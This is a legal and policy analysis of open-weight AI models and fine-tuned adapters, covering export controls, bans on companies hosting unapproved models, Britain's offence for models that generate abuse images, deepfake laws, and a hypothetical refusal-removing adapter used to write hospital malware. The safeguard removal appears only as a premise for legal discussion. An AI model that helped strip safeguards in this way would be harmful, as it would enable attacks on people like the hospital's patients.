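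Export rules have so far not covered published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, but *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded publicly released weights. The Trump administration does not enforce it. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who is downloading them, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. China's policy may matter more to American hobbyists, because so many of them start with Chinese models. In July, Uren reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models.

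### Keeping unapproved models out of companies

A government could accept that private copies will survive and forbid only companies from hosting, selling or using models it has not approved. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. Some earlier bans help answer the first two questions.

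In 2024 the United States banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and then updates to it. People could legally keep using their existing copies, but antivirus software is of little use without updates, so most had a reason to switch. An AI model, by contrast, works as well without updates as it did on the day of its release. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority took action against the DeepSeek chatbot, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the weights of DeepSeek's models remained on Hugging Face.

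China has gone furthest. Since August 2023 it has regulated companies that offer generative AI to the public, many of which must register their models with the authorities. Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store just before the rules took effect. The rules do not apply to people who use a model without offering it to the public. China also blocks Hugging Face, but Chinese programmers get foreign models from mirror sites and domestic hubs. China therefore controls which models its companies may offer to the public, but not which ones people have.

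An American ban would face more legal obstacles. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes bans on open models, but his account of the law is useful to anyone drafting one. The government can put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, but this does not stop an American from downloading its model. A ban on the model file under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance in court. A rule against hosting a model for paying customers would be one such restriction.

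Companies would also be fairly easy to police. Employees might report them, customers ask which model they use, and a regulator could run a descent test on a service's answers. Open Source For You reports that congressional committees were already investigating Airbnb and the coding company Cursor in July 2026 over their use of Chinese AI, and that officials had acknowledged they could not realistically remove or block copies that companies run themselves. That is technically true, but the government could fine a company for using a copy without having to remove it.

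The harder problem is deciding what counts as an approved model. If approval covered only the exact weights that officials had tested, a hospital would need new permission every time it trained an adapter. If approval extended to everything derived from those weights, it would also cover versions whose refusals had been removed. Legislators could approve the original model and require any company that modifies it to keep certain safeguards, which a regulator could test from outside. The Trump administration has not publicly settled such questions, and its framework for advanced models was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes that framework as a de facto licensing system.

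A ban that applied to companies would make some misuse less convenient. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 listings of the image models they studied at two firms that run models for customers. Those customers need no hardware or skill of their own. A ban could end this access at any company that obeys the law. It would also make the largest models hard to use for anyone who cannot afford the hardware. But it could hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered.

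### The surveillance objection

Some legislators want rules that reach individuals as well as companies. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Many readers thought the bill could send a person to prison for up to 20 years for downloading a DeepSeek model. Congress did not pass it. To enforce such a ban against individuals, the authorities would have needed some way of knowing what was on people's computers.

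Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict control of powerful models would require mass surveillance, because people can use them on general-purpose computers. He argued that it would also concentrate power in the few governments and companies that kept full access.

He is right about private use, since a government would have to require software on people's own computers that reports what they do. Such software could search for known files. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022 after strong objections from privacy experts. A newly trained adapter would be much harder to recognise than a known picture, because the software would have to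 monitor the training or read what people typed to their models.

Howard's objection is much weaker against rules for companies. A regulator can stop a cloud company from offering a model without monitoring what people run at home. The risk is that a company ban would miss the most determined abusers, who run models at home, and that disappointed officials would then extend it to home users.

Identity checks at hubs and cloud companies would also be a limited form of surveillance, recording what millions of harmless users download and rent in order to identify a few dangerous ones. Legislators could reduce the intrusion by making companies delete the records after a few months and by requiring a judge's approval before anyone obtained a name.

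## Which laws already apply to individuals directly?

Police investigating a crime can already get a court order for an uploader's name, but publishing an adapter is seldom a crime. The main exceptions concern sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent. Several governments have banned the images, the tools for making them, or both, and these bans apply no matter how little computing the tools use. For other harms, prosecutors and victims would have to rely on general laws about hacking, weapons, helping criminals and negligence.

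### Britain's offence for models that make child abuse images

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in Britain, but the fine-tuned models that offenders use to make them were not. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Jess Phillips told MPs that offenders were also selling these models to each other at a large profit. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use.

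A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers an adapter, a merged model and a website that runs either. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The offence also applies to British citizens and, with some limits, UK residents who act abroad, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). A model hub that did not know what a user had uploaded commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it finds out.

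To convict someone of making a model, prosecutors must prove that the person made or altered it for this use. For possession or supply, they need to prove only that the model is of the banned kind, although the accused has a defence if they can prove that they did not know this and had no cause to suspect it. This reverses the usual burden of proof and makes it easier to convict people who download or resell these models than if prosecutors had to prove knowledge.

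The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is for offenders who optimise models to make abuse images. The offence therefore does not cover a company that releases a general image model, even if abuse is foreseeable.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some of its provisions took effect on 29 June (DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as not in force, and ministers do not appear to have set a date since. Prosecutors cannot use the offence until it takes effect, so it has no enforcement record.

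### How a court could tell what an adapter was for

Nobody can tell an adapter's purpose from its numbers, so a court would have to infer it from the training data, the maker's words and what the adapter does. In the simplest case, police find the training images on the maker's computer. If those are real abuse images, possessing them is already a serious crime and the new offence adds little. The new offence matters more if the maker has deleted the images, or trained the adapter on ordinary photographs of a particular child.

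A model's name and description can be strong evidence of its purpose. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, have discovered dozens of models trained on real victims, according to its *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool*. The government's factsheet describes a webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. The maker of such a model could hardly give an innocent explanation for it. But the page was anonymous, so investigators had nobody to charge despite plenty of evidence of purpose.

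An expert could also run the adapter and compare its output with the original model's. The Act has a defence for people who do this to investigate a crime. If the original almost never produces abuse images and the altered version produces them from innocent requests, that is strong evidence that the adapter was designed to make them. The evidence is much weaker if the adapter was made for adult pornography but will also produce illegal images when a user asks for them. In that case, without incriminating messages, saved requests or advertising, a jury might well have a reasonable doubt about the maker's guilt.

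The Act also lets border officers make a suspect unlock a phone or laptop so they can scan it for known abuse images, which takes about 15 seconds. The scan might find images that a maker used for training if they were already known to police, but it would not detect a new adapter.

### Fake intimate images of adults

Britain has separate offences for fake intimate images of adults. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create or request one without consent, under a provision that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force. Since 29 June, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it a crime to make or supply a tool for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Merely possessing such a tool is not an offence.

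The court asks whether a "reasonable person", considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied the tool to generate purported intimate images. Someone who uploads an adapter for undressing people in photographs therefore can't escape liability by claiming it was meant for artists. The accused has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A website can check who is in a photograph and refuse to process it, but someone who publishes an adapter immediately loses control of it, so their only effective step may be not to publish. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence only in October, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

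The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery", meaning a fake that looks authentic. It does not punish making the tools that produce the fakes. If a fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. According to crypto.news, they had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

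James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone to make over 700 illegal images. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years. That sentence covers all his crimes, including threats of violence, so it is a poor guide to what a person would get for publishing a fake alone. The Act has no offence for the people who made the models he used.

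Federal prosecutors have also cited the Act in seizing the domain names of sites that published fake nude images of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice shared its evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. Living abroad therefore does not always protect a website operator, at least in a country that cooperates with U.S. authorities.

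The European Union's ban on systems that make such images, or child abuse material, has applied only since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It remains unclear whether the ban covers a bare adapter. The European Commission had not proposed the ban; Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and any prison sentence depends on national law. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing fake sexual images that are likely to cause serious harm.

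South Korea goes further than any of these and also punishes viewers. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) gives the maximum sentence there as seven years for creating a sexual deepfake and three years for possessing or watching one.

### General laws on hacking, weapons and terrorism

Of existing laws, those against hacking come closest to covering an adapter that only removes refusals. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits making, adapting or supplying an "article", which can be a program or data, intending that someone will use it to hack. It also prohibits supplying one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. In 2018 a court sentenced Goncalo Esteves to two years for offences that included running a service that let hackers check whether antivirus software would detect their malware.

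The United States has no equally broad offence for hacking tools, but prosecutors can charge a toolmaker with aiding the people who use them. Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He said it had legitimate uses, but he had advertised it on a forum popular with hackers. He pleaded guilty to aiding computer intrusions, and in 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

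German law forbids making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals challenged the law, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that it covers a program only if the developer intended it for crime, not merely because criminals could use it. On that reading, an adapter that helps both investigators and attackers would usually be legal.

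Weapons laws have similar limits. American law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime. It also forbids giving such information to a particular person while knowing that they plan to use it for such a crime. Someone who posts an adapter publicly usually has no particular person in mind, so prosecutors would need to prove that they intended it to be used for a violent crime.

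Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 is broader. Anyone who collects or possesses information likely to be useful to a terrorist, without a reasonable excuse, can be imprisoned for up to 15 years. An adapter trained on bomb-making instructions might qualify as a record of that information. An adapter that only removes refusals probably would not, because the dangerous knowledge is in the original developer's weights.

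### One adapter and one attack

Suppose somebody removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the adapter with the description "answers everything". The uploader never hears from the people who download it. One of them uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers.

A British prosecutor could use section 3A without proving that the adapter contributed to the attack, or even that there was one. Intent would be hard to show, so the case would turn on whether the maker believed that somebody was likely to use the adapter for hacking. If 20,000 people downloaded it and one user in 10,000 would attack someone with it, the chance of at least one attack is

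1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

although any single download is almost certainly harmless. Whether use was "likely" therefore depends on whether the court considers one copy or all of them, which the Act does not settle. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a suspect gave a tool to a closed group of security professionals or posted it openly. That is bad for someone who used a public hub. But the maker must actually have held the belief, and many hobbyists could truthfully say that they were thinking about fiction.

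An American prosecutor would have a harder case. To convict the maker of aiding the attack, the government must prove that someone committed the crime and that the maker meant to help it succeed. The Supreme Court applied similar principles in a civil case, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), when it held that Mexico could not sue gun manufacturers for aiding illegal sales merely by alleging that they knew some dealers sold to traffickers and did too little about it. A maker who suspects that some unknown downloader may be a criminal has done less to help any particular crime than those manufacturers allegedly did.

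If the hospital sued for negligence, it would have to show that the maker owed it a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused its loss. It would not have to prove that the maker intended or expected an attack. The claim could easily fail on causation. The original model might have written the malware anyway, since leading open-weight models have rarely refused hacking tasks. Even if it would have refused, other altered versions were probably available, and the maker could argue that the attacker would have used one of those. The hospital would first need evidence that the attacker had used this adapter, most likely from a seized computer.

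The attacker's crime is another obstacle. English courts seldom hold one person liable for failing to prevent a stranger's deliberate harm. American courts often treat such a crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. The hospital could argue that this exception applies, but even if it won, the defendant probably couldn't pay the judgment.

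| Legal route | What the maker must have thought | Must an attack have happened? | Must the adapter have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hacking-tool offence, intent | Intended use for hacking | No | No |
| British hacking-tool offence, belief | Believed such use was likely | No | No |
| American aiding offence | Intended to help the crime | Yes | Yes, though the crime need not have depended on it |
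| Negligence claim | Should have foreseen the danger | Yes, with a loss | Yes, normally the loss must have depended on it |

The result would change if the maker had advertised the adapter on a criminal forum or answered questions there about ransomware, because the case would then look much more like Huddleston's, even with an identical file. A person who damaged a model's safeguards by accident would commit none of these offences, and a negligence claim would face all of the same problems.

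### Comparison with compute thresholds

These laws reach many more people than compute thresholds do, because an offence that applies to "a person" includes a hobbyist with one graphics card. But each law covers only a particular harm. No offence in Britain, the United States or the European Union appears to forbid merely publishing a text model that doesn't refuse requests.

These laws are only slightly better for identifying the person responsible. When there is an offence, police can obtain search warrants and ask foreign forces for help, which a regulator enforcing a compute threshold could not easily do to find a hobbyist. But police still need a reason to start looking. The people Strahler harassed could complain about him, whereas an adapter has no victim until somebody uses it, and that victim may never learn which model was involved.

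The penalties also suit individuals better, since even a student with no money to pay a fine can't ignore a prison sentence. But people can't be imprisoned unless they are arrested, so prison is no threat to someone in a country that won't cooperate.

There is little evidence that these laws change behaviour. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Britain's offence for the models was not in force, so the increase is not evidence against it. The images themselves were illegal throughout, but their numbers still grew. The count also depends on how hard analysts look, and there might have been even more images without the ban.

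### Whether punishment comes too late

Punishment is a poor answer to an attack that could kill thousands of people. No sentence would be proportionate or bring back the victims, and someone willing to start a pandemic may not fear prison.

An offence can apply before any harm occurs. Section 72 will apply before anyone has made an image, and section 3A applies before anyone has hacked a computer. Legislators could write a similar offence for making or supplying an adapter intended to help build a biological weapon, and police could then act as soon as they learned of it. But thousands of people might already have downloaded the adapter, and a single maker whom the law didn't deter could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Such an offence therefore can't be the main protection against mass-casualty weapons, and keeping the knowledge out of the original model is a better one.

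A narrow offence also places very little burden on lawful fine-tuners. A blogger who trains a model on old posts, for example, would have nothing to register, test or report. That light burden can make the offence worth having even though it deters only some of the people it targets.

Section 72 has defences for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people investigating crime, but none for independent researchers. A separate provision lets ministers authorise chosen organisations to test models. These narrow exceptions may be acceptable for child abuse images, since few researchers need to make them. A weapons offence would need a broader exemption, because universities and companies do much of the work of finding out what altered models can do.
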